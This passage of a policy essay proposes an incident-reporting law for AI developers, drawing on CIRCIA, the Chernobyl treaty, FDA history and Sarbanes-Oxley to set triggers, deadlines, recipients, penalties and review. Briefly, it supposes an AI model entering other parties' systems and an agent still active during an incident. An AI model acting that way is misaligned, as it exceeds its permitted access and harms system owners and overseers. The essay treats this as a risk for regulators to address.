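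| Deadline | 72 hours from the first sign of a possible incident, then updates | 24 hours if the danger continues, otherwise 72 hours, then updates |
| Recipient | CISA only | One named federal agency, and anyone whose systems the model entered |
| Penalty | None | A daily fine for late reports and a larger one for false reports; a senior executive signs each report |
| Review date | None | Public review after three years, with no automatic expiry |

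The trigger responds to a weakness in the Chernobyl notification treaty, which let the government responsible for an accident judge whether it was significant abroad. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had wanted a government's own emergency measures to trigger the warning. Similarly, the last trigger in the AI version would require a developer that shuts down a model to file a report. This might make developers hesitate to shut a model down, but the other triggers would still apply. The Solarium bill mostly required actual harm, which would exclude many of the near misses that regulators most need to study.

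Chernobyl also supports the shorter deadline. A 72-hour limit would have run until 29 April 1986, a day after Swedish workers detected the radiation. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, CISA's proposed rule starts the clock when a company "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred, giving the company time to investigate first. The Solarium bill started it when a company first became aware of a possible incident. The earlier start is better when an AI agent may still be active, even though it will produce more false alarms.

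Naming a single agency would avoid a dispute like the one between the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, which delayed the food and drug bill for years. It should not be an agency that approves models, because it might have to investigate its own mistake. Eisenhower used similar reasoning in 1958 when he left the job of determining the causes of air accidents to a body that did not run air traffic control. The duty to tell the owners of affected systems follows the treaty adopted after Chernobyl, which requires a government to warn affected countries as well as the IAEA.

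Penalties are harder to set. The Solarium bill barred every level of government from using a company's report to regulate that company. This encourages honesty, but an agency that learned of a dangerous model from a report could not act on what it learned. An AI law could instead keep the report out of any case about the original incident while letting the agency use it to stop a continuing danger. Fines should be small enough that officials will impose them, because, as the FDA's lawyer argued in 1962, nobody uses a penalty as drastic as closing a company. The idea of requiring an executive's signature comes from Sarbanes-Oxley. Research on that rule was inconclusive, but signing takes little effort and makes it harder for managers to claim that nobody told them.

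The cyber law shows that a review date needs a starting date. The AI version should put working definitions in the statute and bring them into force after 90 days, whether or not the agency has finished its rule. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if the government missed its deadline. Under the AI version, a company would have to report even if the agency missed its deadline, so its lobbyists would gain nothing by delaying the agency. Experience with section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that regulators could lighten the rule for small developers even without the threat of expiry. Congress might ignore the three-year review, but companies would still have to report.
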